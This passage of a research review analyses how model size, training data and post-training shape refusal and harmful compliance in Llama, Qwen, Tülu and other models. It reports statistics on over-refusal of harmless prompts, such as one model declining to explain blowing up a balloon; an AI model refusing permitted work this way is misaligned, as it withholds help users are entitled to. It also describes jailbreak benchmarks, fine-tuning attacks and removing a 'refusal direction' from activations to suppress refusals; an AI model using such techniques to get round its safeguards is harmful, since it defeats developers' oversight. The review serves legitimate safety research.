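$$\sum_{k} \left(\delta_{k,\,32\text{B}} - \delta_{k,\,7\text{B}}\right), \qquad k \in \{D, Q, S, M, R\}$$

The result shows that the change depended on model size, but not whether the larger model gained more from the extra tokens, got different safety data or had a fault that Alibaba fixed.

The last possibility deserves attention because nearly all of Qwen1.5 32B's refusals came when it was given a persona. The difference in differences is zero without a persona and around 50 points with a persona and free answers, a setting in which the model refused 52% of the prompts.

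Floor effects also complicate the comparison. Qwen1.5 7B refused only 0.39% of prompts, so its rate had little room to fall. Log-odds reduce this problem, and on that scale the 7B rate fell by 0.72. Qwen2.5 32B refused none of the 47,010 prompts, so its log-odds are undefined. In such cases statisticians often use three divided by the number of trials as a 95% upper limit, which here is 0.006%. Using that limit, the 32B rate fell by at least 8.1 in log-odds, far more than the 7B rate, so the floor doesn't explain the whole difference between the sizes.

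In the OR-Bench study by Cui and colleagues, acceptance of toxic prompts rose from 5.0% to 9.0% between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and from 21.3% to 30.0% between the 70B models. The increase was larger for the 70B models in percentage points (8.7 against 4.0) but larger for the 8B models in relative terms (80% against 41%).

| Change from Llama 3 to 3.1 | 8B | 70B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
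| Percentage points | +4.0 | +8.7 | 70B |
| Log-odds | +0.63 | +0.46 | 8B |

The new recipe appears to have loosened the large model more than the small one on one scale and less on the other, so the conclusion would depend on which scale a researcher reported. With about 650 prompts, the difference between the sizes could be due to chance on either scale.

Meta's size-specific safety data may also explain part of any difference between the Llama 3.1 sizes. Comparing sizes doesn't remove the effect of architecture either, because only the small model gained grouped-query attention between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

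Comparing models at a second size would be far more useful if a developer changed one thing only at that size. Qwen2 comes closest because it used a larger dataset for its 0.5B model than for its other sizes, but that dataset was also less strictly filtered, so both the number of tokens and the quality of the data may have affected the results.

### Does stability within a family point to post-training?

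Al Hasan and Biswas report that refusal and compliance vary less within a model family, across both generations and sizes, than between families. They infer from this relative stability that post-training objectives shape safety behaviour more than architecture or size does.

The paper's statistical support is an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The analysis covers three Llama and three Qwen models on ToxiGen, which uses statements about social groups. It gave F = 5.73 (p = 0.07) for false refusals and F = 3.42 (p = 0.14) for harmful compliance. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, which the paper attributes to the small number of generations.

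Anyone can recompute the first value from the published rates. The Llama models refused 6.62%, 17.08% and 8.61% of the harmless statements, an average of 10.77%. The Qwen models refused 3.24%, 2.67% and 3.32%, an average of 3.08%. The squared deviations add up to 88.8 between the families and 62.0 within them, with one and four degrees of freedom:

$$F = \frac{88.8 / 1}{62.0 / 4} \approx 5.73$$

Llama accounts for 61.7 of the within-family sum of squares of 62.0. The Qwen models are stable, with a variance of about 0.13, but Llama's variance is about 31, some 250 times as large. Standard ANOVA assumes that the groups have equal variance. Welch's test, which drops that assumption, gives p ≈ 0.14 for the same six numbers. Repeating the ANOVA with the audit's false refusal rates on BOLD, XSTest and OR-Bench gives F values of 2.5, 3.5 and 7.7, with p-values of about 0.19, 0.13 and 0.05. The families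 probably differ, but it is harder to argue that Llama's behaviour stayed the same.

The ANOVA can't support an inference about size, however large F is, because all six models have seven or eight billion parameters. Results for the larger models in the audit suggest that Llama's caution does not extend to every size. Llama 3.3 70B refused 1.99% of the harmless ToxiGen statements, less than any of the three small Qwen models. It also gave unsafe answers to 4.36% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, compared with 0.46% for Llama 3.1 8B. This profile is very different from that of the small Llama models, but size may not be the reason, because Llama 3.3 is also a later release.

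The inference about architecture fails for a different reason, which is that architecture also persists within a family. The Llama models share a basic design, and so do the Qwen models. Stable behaviour within a family would therefore fit an explanation based on architecture as well as one based on post-training. It would also fit explanations based on pretraining data filters, annotation guidelines or refusal policy, since a developer tends to keep these from one generation to the next.

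Meta and Alibaba both changed their preference methods with each generation, so post-training was one of the less stable parts of the recipe. If refusal had stayed constant despite these changes, that would suggest the preference method matters little. Refusal policy is a more plausible source of lasting differences between families, because developers choose it deliberately and can pursue it with any method. However, this argument is based on how companies work, and the ANOVA neither supports nor contradicts it.

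### Regressions over many models

A pooled regression takes the shared-effect assumption further by treating each of many models as one observation and estimating how an outcome varies with features such as size, tokens or date. Its usefulness depends on which features it includes. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their refusal data and found that the choice of model mattered most, ahead of the task, the persona and the wording. But they gave each model its own coefficient. Relative to Llama 2 13B, the coefficient is −0.47 for Llama 2 7B and −3.59 for Llama 3 8B, and the gap of 3.12 log-odds is again the effect of the whole change of recipe. Such coefficients stop being meaningful when refusals are close to zero. The value for Qwen2.5 32B is −19.34, which implies odds of refusal about 250 million times lower than Llama 2 13B's, but the study had only 127,010 prompts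 per model.

Three other regressions describe models by their features instead of their names.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked why newer base models do better on benchmarks than older ones with the same training compute. They tested 56 base models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above the guessing rate $r$, and $\epsilon$ is random error. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and does not stand for parameter count. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

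The team suspected that newer models had received more training on the type of task being tested, which they distinguish from training on the test questions themselves. They couldn't observe this training directly, so they tried to equalize it by giving every model the same fine-tuning before the test, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU or 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage then shrank to less than one point on both tests.

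Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, older models given the extra practice outscored untreated ones by 9 and 22 points, similar to the original gaps between new and old models. Training both groups removed these gaps. The second used two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, on which newer models had no advantage in the usual format. When the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The adjustment removed less of the newer models' advantage on harder tests. On MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten answer options, it reduced the advantage only from 3.6 to 2.4 points.

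This is much stronger evidence than a plain regression, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause. But compute combines size and tokens, so the regression still can't distinguish a larger model from one trained on more text. The causal reading also assumes that practice has diminishing returns and that the models were fine-tuned enough to reach them. In an appendix, the researchers repeat the analysis on 36 instruction and chat models and get similar results, but they measure knowledge and reasoning, not refusals.

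Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, used more features. They recorded the size, token count and architectural details of 92 base models, along with the mix of web text, code, books and other sources in the training data. Developers often keep that mix secret, so the team also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and classified them. Where the real mix was known, the share of web-like text in a model's output correlated strongly with the share in its training data (r = 0.92).

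A decision-tree model predicted each model's benchmark scores, once from size and number of tokens alone and once with the most useful additional features. The additional features reduced the prediction error by 3 to 28%, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, the average error fell from 3.97 to 3.54 points. Most of the influential features concerned data or scale, and other architectural details had minor effects. Data composition therefore provides information beyond the number of tokens.

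The closest measure of safety in that study is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Models whose output resembled web text did worse on it. Liu and colleagues tried to confirm this by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures. Accuracy moved in the expected direction, but a second measure was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. They describe their main analysis as observational and excluded models with post-training, so it provides no evidence about preference methods.

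Nakao and Takemoto (2026) ran the third regression, on harmful compliance, in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated medical ethics. For 45 open-weight models, they regressed the violation rate on log size and release date, allowing each model family its own baseline. An increase of one standard deviation in log size was associated with a violation rate 10.5 points lower, and the same increase in release date with a rate 13.0 points lower.

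After this adjustment, the estimated variation between families was practically zero. That seems to contradict Al Hasan and Biswas's view that family is what matters. Nakao and Takemoto call their own estimate suggestive because it rests on only four families. Age and family are also correlated in their sample. The Llama models all date from 2024, while the Qwen and Gemma models continue into 2026. Llama had the highest average violation rate, 80.7%, but the regression can't show whether this is because the models are old or because Meta made them. The observations also aren't fully independent, because 14 of the 45 models are medical versions that other groups built on Llama, Qwen or Gemma.

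The sample starts in January 2024, so the overall trend towards fewer violations does not conflict with the rise in harmful compliance from Llama 2 to Llama 3 on SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench. Pooling can also hide patterns within a family. Across all 72 models, the violation rate and the false refusal rate were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.10). But the correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models, so versions with fewer violations in these families tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

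| Regression | Models | Features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | 56 base models | compute, trained before or after November 2023 | accuracy, before and after equal practice |
| Liu and colleagues | 92 base models | size, tokens, architecture, data mix | benchmark scores, including truthfulness |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 45 open-weight models | size, release date, family | harmful instructions followed |

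Only one of these regressions has a safety outcome, and it uses release date in place of the training recipe. Its release-date coefficient combines the effects of everything developers changed over time, including tokens, data and preference methods.

Adding token counts to such a regression would help less than one might expect, because they grow with time. Across the six small Llama and Qwen models from Llama 2 to Qwen2.5, the correlation between the release month and the logarithm of the token count is about 0.87. When two features correlate at $r$, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of

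$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

which is about 2 here. A researcher would need roughly four times as many models to estimate the two effects as precisely as if they were unrelated. More models can't make up for the features that developers keep to themselves, and for refusal those are probably the important ones, such as the amount of safety data, the share of borderline prompts and the policy given to annotators.

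## What do models built on the same base show about post-training?

If two chat models come from the same base model, they have the same parameter count, pretraining tokens and pretraining data, so any difference in behaviour must come from post-training. The difference can be large. Four developers' chat models derived from Llama 3.1 70B range from 58 to 88 on the same 100-point safety score. In the notation for release comparisons, the two pretraining terms disappear and three remain:

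$$\Delta Y = \delta_S + \delta_M + \delta_R$$

Comparing finished chat models does not separate the effects of the post-training data, the preference method and the refusal policy. An experiment that changes only one of them can isolate its effect.

### Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B

Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024 as a 70B chat model, and its documentation page *Llama 3.3* says there is no pretrained version. The Meta representative said the base is unchanged, and the model card on Hugging Face likewise lists Llama 3.1 70B as the base model. A reply to another question on the site, User8213's *Base Model?*, gives the same answer. The card also gives Llama 3.3 the same data cutoff and the same 7.0 million GPU-hours as Llama 3.1 70B. Both score 86.0 on MMLU, but Llama 3.3 scores higher on MATH (77.0 against 68.0) and IFEval (92.1 against 87.5). The two models use the same prompt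 format, so a mismatched chat template is unlikely to distort a comparison between them.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who headed generative AI at Meta, credited new post-training techniques "including online preference optimization" in a post quoted in heise online's *Llama 3.3*. The Decoder's *Meta's new Llama 3.3 aims for efficiency with lower computing needs* reports that Meta credited a new alignment process and advances in online reinforcement learning. Such methods, like Qwen2's online DPO, train a model on answers it has just generated, but Meta did not name the algorithm in either statement. The Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1 model cards both mention over 25 million synthetic fine-tuning examples, but the Llama 3.3 card doesn't specify whether they are the same ones. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry lists the fine-tuning data as undisclosed. Even in this unusually close pair, then,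 the effects of data and method can't be separated.

Meta's card has no safety scores, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model wrote the questions, and the team kept those that a safety classifier labeled unsafe. An automated judge decided whether each response complied. The intervals in the table assume that the questions are independent.

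| Topic | Questions | Llama 3.1 70B complied (%) | Llama 3.3 70B complied (%) | Fall in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 283 | 39 | 18 | 21 (14 to 28) |
| Chemical | 312 | 41 | 21 | 20 (13 to 27) |
| Cyber | 516 | 19 | 12 | 7 (3 to 11) |

Harmful compliance fell by about half on the biological and chemical questions. Loss of knowledge doesn't explain the drop, because the two models' scores on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge differ by at most two points in any of the three subjects.

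Dombrowski and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their plots because it overlapped with Llama 3.3 70B. The overlap cannot mean that the two models were equally compliant, because their compliance differs in the table. They also describe Llama 3.3 70B as much more compliant than the other models in the family, but this is true only of the models they plotted.

Llama 3.1 70B was unusual for its generation. The 8B model complied with at most 2% of the questions on any topic and the 405B model with at most 6%, although Meta describes one general post-training pipeline for all three sizes. Llama 3.3 may have corrected a weakness specific to the 70B model, for instance in its mix of safety training data, and the new preference method may have had little to do with it. The test also contains no harmless questions on similar subjects, so one can't tell whether Llama 3.3 got better at recognising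 dangerous questions or became more cautious about the whole subject.

Google's Gemma 1.1, the successive versions of Mistral 7B Instruct and the July 2025 updates of Qwen3 are other candidates for this kind of comparison, but few refusal tests cover both the old and new versions. For example, *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success rates of 65.5% for version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, 12.75% for Llama 3 8B and 9.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, but did not test the other Mistral versions.

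### Tülu 3 and Meta's own chat models

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 on the Llama 3.1 8B and 70B base models and published scores after each stage of post-training. The safety score in *Tulu 3* (2024) is the average of six tests, four of which appear separately in the table. HarmBench has 321 plain harmful requests, DoAnythingNow wraps such requests in 300 jailbreak prompts, and JailbreakTrigger has 400 prompts based on 13 kinds of attack. The score on these three is the percentage of prompts the model refused, while the XSTest score is the percentage of correct decisions on safe and unsafe prompts together.

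| Model | Average of six tests | HarmBench | XSTest | JailbreakTrigger | DoAnythingNow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 75.2 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 78.8 | 45.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 93.1 | 98.4 | 90.4 | 95.8 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 87.2 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 85.5 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 85.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 76.5 | 80.6 | 87.1 | 71.0 | 80.0 |
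| Tülu 3 70B after SFT | 94.4 | 98.8 | 91.1 | 95.3 | 93.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B after DPO | 89.0 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.0 | 69.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 88.3 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 86.7 | 67.7 |

The final Tülu models beat Meta's by 10 points at 8B and 12 points at 70B. Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.0, almost the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, although it has a different company's base model. Nemotron (69.0) and Hermes 3 (57.9), also derived from Llama 3.1 70B, scored lower than Meta's model. Average scores for models sharing a base thus differed by as much as 30 points.

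That average favors cautious models, because four of the six tests contain only prompts that a model should refuse. A model that refused everything would score 100 on those four, 44 on XSTest and at least 50 on WildJailbreakTest, which both include harmless prompts. Its average would be at least 82, higher than the average of either Meta model. But Tülu's lead does not come from refusing everything, since its XSTest accuracy is about the same as Meta's at 8B and five points higher at 70B.

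The choice of tests may also favour Tülu. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, the two missing from the table, come from projects whose data many developers use for safety training. Leaving them out reduces Tülu's lead to 9 points at 8B and 6 to 7 at 70B. On DoAnythingNow, Meta's 70B model beats the final Tülu model by 12 points, though Tülu led by 14 after SFT.

The comparison shows that a base model does not determine how its chat versions refuse. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) supports this with evidence from models' internal activations. Shifting these activations in a particular direction can often trigger refusals, but the direction found in the Llama 3.1 8B base model had only a limited effect on its post-trained versions. The comparison with Tülu doesn't show which part of post-training made Tülu safer on most tests, because the two developers used different SFT examples,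 preference data, training stages and rules about what to refuse.

### The same algorithm can raise or lower refusal

Comparing the stages of Tülu 3 with each other is more informative than comparing Tülu 3 with Meta's models, because each stage starts from the previous stage's model. DPO lowered the safety average by about six points at 8B and five at 70B. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, with refusals on DoAnythingNow falling by 19 and 25 points. In the same step, accuracy on XSTest, which uses plain borderline prompts, rose by two to four points.

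*Similar Models Learn Differently* reports a similar loss in its experiments with Pythia 1B. One experiment used training pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. These votes reflect general preferences, and few concern safety. After DPO on this data, the refusal rate on harmful prompts was 9.1 percentage points lower than after SFT for the copy pretrained on extra web text, and 6.8 points lower for the copy pretrained on safety text. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, the rates fell by 15.5 and 11.7 points, respectively.

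With other preference pairs, DPO has the opposite effect and makes the model more cautious. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied DPO to a model already fine-tuned on safety reasoning, using pairs meant to reinforce a safety policy. When the pairs were selected by standard sampling, the safety score reached 100%, but the share of harmless prompts that the model answered dropped to as little as 51.82%. The paper's own method of constructing pairs kept this share at 80.67% on XSTest, compared with 91.84% before DPO.

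DPO can also leave XSTest accuracy nearly unchanged. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 91.6% for the 7B reasoning model after SFT, 91.6% after DPO and 90.9% after the final stage.

These results come from different models and tests, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared. But DPO made some models refuse less and others more, which fits the earlier argument that the direction of the change depends on the preference pairs.

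Pair quality matters too. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B did better after DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs than after DPO on the larger set they came from. In a related test on Qwen2.5 1.5B, attacks that tell the model not to refuse succeeded 24.0% of the time after training on 1,000 high-quality pairs and 25.0% of the time after training on 5,000 pairs from the full dataset. Each figure comes from a single run, so the one-point difference means little, but the smaller set did about as well.

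### Changing only the wording of refusals

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the harmful requests in the post-training data fixed and edited only the answers. They fine-tuned four base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. A typical safety answer in their data combines a stock refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They removed one part or the other, or moved the statement elsewhere in the answer. They also compared rationales that name the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, with rationales that refer only to "this kind of behavior".

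All versions used the same requests and training settings. None of the safety answers provides the requested help, so the policy on what to decline is also the same. The table shows the percentage of test prompts that the resulting models complied with.

| Safety answers in training | Llama, AdvBench (harmful) | Llama, MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | Llama, XSTest (safe prompts) | Mistral, XSTest (safe prompts) |
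|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 49 |
| Statement in the middle | 3 | 3 | 58 | 57 |
| Statement at the end | 2 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 56 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 75 |
| Rationale naming the request | 4 | 5 | 80 | 83 |
| Generic rationale | 3 | 2 | 66 | 69 |

Llama complied with 71% of safe prompts when trained on rationales alone, compared with 48% when trained on bare statements. With 250 prompts, the 95% interval for that increase is roughly 15 to 31 points. Moving the statement from the beginning of the answer to the end raised compliance by 21 points, even though the words in the training data stayed almost the same.

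Kim and Kim explain this by distinguishing two cues in a prompt, its meaning and its surface wording. If hundreds of prompts with alarming words all lead to the same opening sentence, a model can learn to produce that sentence whenever such words appear. One of their models, trained on statements followed by rationales, declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained only on rationales explained how, but still warned against blowing up a house. Writing a rationale requires more attention to what the user wants, especially when the rationale must name the action, which would explain why the specific rationales worked best.

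Kim and Kim found the same trend with larger safety datasets. With the number of safety examples fixed at 256, Llama's compliance with safe XSTest prompts still ranged from 39% to 80%, depending on how the answers were written. A developer who reports only the number of safety examples therefore omits an important influence on compliance.

Rationales may slightly increase compliance with harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of such requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 1% to 6% for Mistral when rationales replaced bare statements. The discrimination measure $d'$ indicates whether the models became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or just more lenient. Llama's $d'$ rises from 1.8 to 2.6 with AdvBench as the harmful set, but only from 2.0 to 2.1 with MaliciousInstruct, so most of the gain in helpfulness on the second test could come from leniency.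 These estimates are imprecise because the models complied with so few harmful requests. Under jailbreaks and other harder tests, the rationale-only Llama model complied slightly less often than the statement-only one, with averages of 20% and 25%.

The experiment used small fine-tuning sets and no preference training, so the effect could be weaker in a full commercial pipeline. Still, Kim and Kim's results suggest that edits like Meta's for Llama 3.1, which rewrote the tone of refusals and limited stock apologies, could reduce false refusals without more training tokens or a different preference method.

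### Choosing different safety examples

Developers can also change which requests the safety data contains. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) fine-tuned Tülu 2 7B on different mixtures of plain and adversarial prompts, both harmful and harmless. Using all four types gave the best safety on both plain and adversarial requests.

Zhang and colleagues kept the number of safety examples fixed and varied how they chose them. They fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B chat model on seven ordinary tasks, which can weaken refusals even if the task data is harmless. To counteract this, they added 1% of safety examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset. The average attack success rate across the seven tasks was 59.23% with randomly chosen examples and 13.70% with examples chosen to address the model's weaknesses.

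Their selection method compares the model's own answer to each harmful request with the safe answer in the dataset. It uses the model's internal activations to estimate how strongly each answer resembles a refusal, and prioritizes requests with the largest gap between the two. A simpler experiment shows that this helps because a model learns little from examples it already handles well. The team divided harmful requests into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely, and gave all of them the same one-sentence refusal as the target. Training on the second group led to lower attack success than training on the first in all three models tested.

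This experiment tested the repair of a finished chat model, where a large effect is easier to get than in a full post-training run. The attack success rate also does not measure false refusals, which might have increased. But the model, the tasks and the amount of safety data were the same, so the 46-point difference is due to the choice of examples.

### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

Researchers can measure the effect of a preference method only by training the same starting model on the same judgments with different algorithms. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) comes closest to this for safety. Its data came from SafeRLHF, whose answer pairs are labeled for safety as well as preference. After PPO, 99.5% of the model's answers were safe. Standard DPO did worse, but the researchers found several ways to improve it.

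One change was to fine-tune the starting model on answers from the preference dataset before DPO, to make it more familiar with them. Another was to remove pairs whose answers had the same safety label. If both answers are unsafe, DPO still raises the probability of one relative to the other, which teaches the model nothing about avoiding harm. Removing pairs with matching labels made the model much safer, but removing those with two safe answers greatly reduced its helpfulness.

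The most informative change was iterative DPO. The researchers had the model generate new answers, labeled them with a reward model, and trained on the resulting pairs. The safety rate was then comparable to PPO's. The DPO loss was the same as before, so the earlier gap was probably due largely to the training answers. PPO always trains on fresh answers and standard DPO does not, so switching between the two methods also changes the training data.

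PPO and iterative DPO gave similar results on safety and helpfulness, but the study does not report how often the models refused harmless prompts that look dangerous. The two methods may still differ in how many false refusals they cause.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) provides evidence that the algorithm can matter. It tests ways of training vision-language models to decline questions when an image doesn't contain enough information to answer them. The paper compares SFT, DPO and ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in a single step. In one test condition, SFT and ORPO produced refusal rates of 84 to 95%. DPO produced 89% in Qwen2.5-VL 7B but only 40% and 31% in two InternVL3 models, so its effect depended heavily on the starting model. However, declining for lack of evidence is a different skill from recognising a harmful request, and the low rates might also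 reflect training settings poorly suited to DPO.

Post-training data has a better-supported effect on refusal than the preference algorithm does. Without changing the algorithm, Kim and Kim changed false refusals by more than 20 points by editing answers, and Zhang and colleagues changed attack success by 46 points by choosing different examples. On safety, the gap between PPO and DPO closed once DPO also learned from new answers. The algorithm could still have its own effect in large models, but measuring it would require training the same base with each algorithm, using the same prompts and equally fresh answers, then testing on both harmful and harmless requests.

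## What do base models and pretraining experiments show about tokens and data?

Pretraining alone can affect refusal. Some base models decline about half of harmful requests, and changing the pretraining text changes how well a model's refusals persist through later training. There is much less evidence about the effect of the number of tokens, and the only refusal data on this come from a model with about one billion parameters.

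### Refusals before chat training

In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark to three base models, Qwen1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to a chat version of each. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports a lower rate for a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 21% of 100 harmful prompts. A version of that model with only supervised fine-tuning added refused 99%.

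A base model only continues text, so researchers present a harmful request as one side of a conversation and let the model write the assistant's reply. If assistants in its training text usually decline such requests, a refusal is a likely continuation. The refusal rate depends heavily on how the prompt describes the assistant. Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers, and all of them when it also described a helpful and polite assistant. In many of those refusals, the model wrote that it was incapable of the task. A base model therefore has no single refusal rate, and the gap between 21% and 48% may come from the prompts rather than the models.

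Both studies counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of the response. This is less reliable for base models, which more often phrase refusals in unusual ways or output "I cannot" as part of an "I don't know" answer rather than a refusal.

The ability to recognise a harmful request seems to come largely from pretraining. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned four base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on answers without the instructions. They mixed up to 500 refusals into about 1,000 ordinary answers. Even without the requests that had led to the refusals, the models declined unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on instruction-answer pairs, with similar rates of false refusal. The refusals explained which safety rule applied, so fine-tuning still taught the models what to decline, but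 the ability to match a new request to the rule came from pretraining.

### A direction that switches refusal on and off

While a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for refusal in these numbers by averaging them over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracting:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

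The result $r$ is the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations often makes a model refuse harmless requests. To suppress refusals, researchers remove the part of every activation $h$ that lies along $r$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, for example, if the direction is (1, 0), the edit changes an activation of (3, 4) to (0, 4).

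If a direction found in a chat model also works in its base model, chat training may have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. The 2024 experiments found such directions for Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' refusals to over 88% of harmful requests, and removing it nearly eliminated them. In LLaMA 1 7B, adding a direction also caused refusals, but removing one did not stop them. The direction from its base model often produced what the researchers called incompetent refusals, in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't help.

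*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* tested transfer the other way, from base model to chat model. The table shows chat models' refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts after an edit removed a direction, and on 100 harmless prompts after an edit added one.

| Chat model | Harmful refused, no edit (%) | Own direction removed (%) | Base direction removed (%) | Harmless refused, own direction added (%) | Harmless refused, base direction added (%) |
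|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |

The paper concludes that base directions transfer poorly to all three chat models. The results clearly support this for Gemma and Llama, but in Qwen the base direction removed most refusals, so Qwen's base and chat models seem to share much of the refusal mechanism. Gemma's chat direction works in the base model, but its base direction hardly works in the chat model, so chat training may have kept the base model's mechanism and added another.

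The weak transfer in Llama may have a simpler cause. The direction barely controls refusal even in the base model, where removing it lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. Post-training also matters. The same base direction made Meta's chat model refuse 8% of harmless prompts and an SFT-only model on the same base refuse 85%.

### Why would a base model refuse?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted many of its replies online, including refusals. Training on these replies could explain why the Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 base models often refuse in the style of a chat model. It can't be the whole explanation, because Meta collected LLaMA 1's web data before ChatGPT's release, and that model still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version. Ordinary web pages also contain many sentences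 like "Sorry, I can't help with that", written by people who don't know the answer.

Filtering is another possible explanation. Google filtered the pretraining data for Gemma 2 to reduce the risk of unsafe output. If a filter removes pages where someone answers a dangerous question but keeps pages where someone declines, refusals become a larger share of the replies the model learns from.

The instruction data that the Qwen team mixed into pretraining may also contribute, since some of the examples may have been refusals.

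Finally, a more capable base model may be better at working out what a responsible assistant would write. LLaMA 1 sometimes repeated the request, so its different style of refusal may reflect weaker ability rather than the absence of ChatGPT text. But Llama 3.1 8B has a lower published refusal rate than LLaMA 1 7B, the opposite of what we would expect if capability were the main cause. This is only weak evidence against the capability explanation, because the two studies used different requests and prompts.

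All four explanations predict more refusals, or more polished ones, in newer base models. Three models from three developers are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and the largest model is 18 times the size of the smallest. Testing the explanations requires training models that differ only in their data.

### Changing the pretraining data at 1.7 billion parameters

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, changing the data in stages. They scored web text for risk from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained one model only on text scored 0. For the next, they added moderately risky text that a language model had rewritten to explain the dangers. They then turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and finally into educational articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

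All models got the same kind of instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. The team then fine-tuned them on GSM8K's word problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The table shows the attack success rate on harmful requests after the GSM8K fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
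| Plus rewritten risky text | 33.6 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0 |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly less robust. The large improvements came from adding text that demonstrates or explains safe behaviour. Touvron and colleagues left toxic text in the Llama 2 corpus because they thought it would make safe behaviour easier to learn, which fits the first result.

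Adding a warning tag inside harmful passages during pretraining lowered the rate to about 8%. When the team introduced the tag only in instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%, so the training stage at which a model sees the tag can matter.

The base models differed before instruction tuning. When Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as text to be continued, the standard base model complied with 44% and the safety-trained one with 11%. Immediately after instruction tuning, however, attack success was near zero for both. A researcher who compared only the chat models on plain harmful requests would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference. Comparisons of Llama or Qwen releases could miss an effect of pretraining data in the same way, unless they include attacks or further fine-tuning.

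The paper is less clear about whether false refusals increased. Its introduction mentions a modest increase, but its results section reports no apparent increase on 300 harmless requests.

Others have tested the same models with mixed results. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, removed a refusal direction and found that models trained on several kinds of safety data kept more of their refusals than those trained on unfiltered or only filtered text. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that variants of a filtered model did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. The team could also bypass the models' safety training by putting a series of examples in the prompt.

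### The last text a model reads

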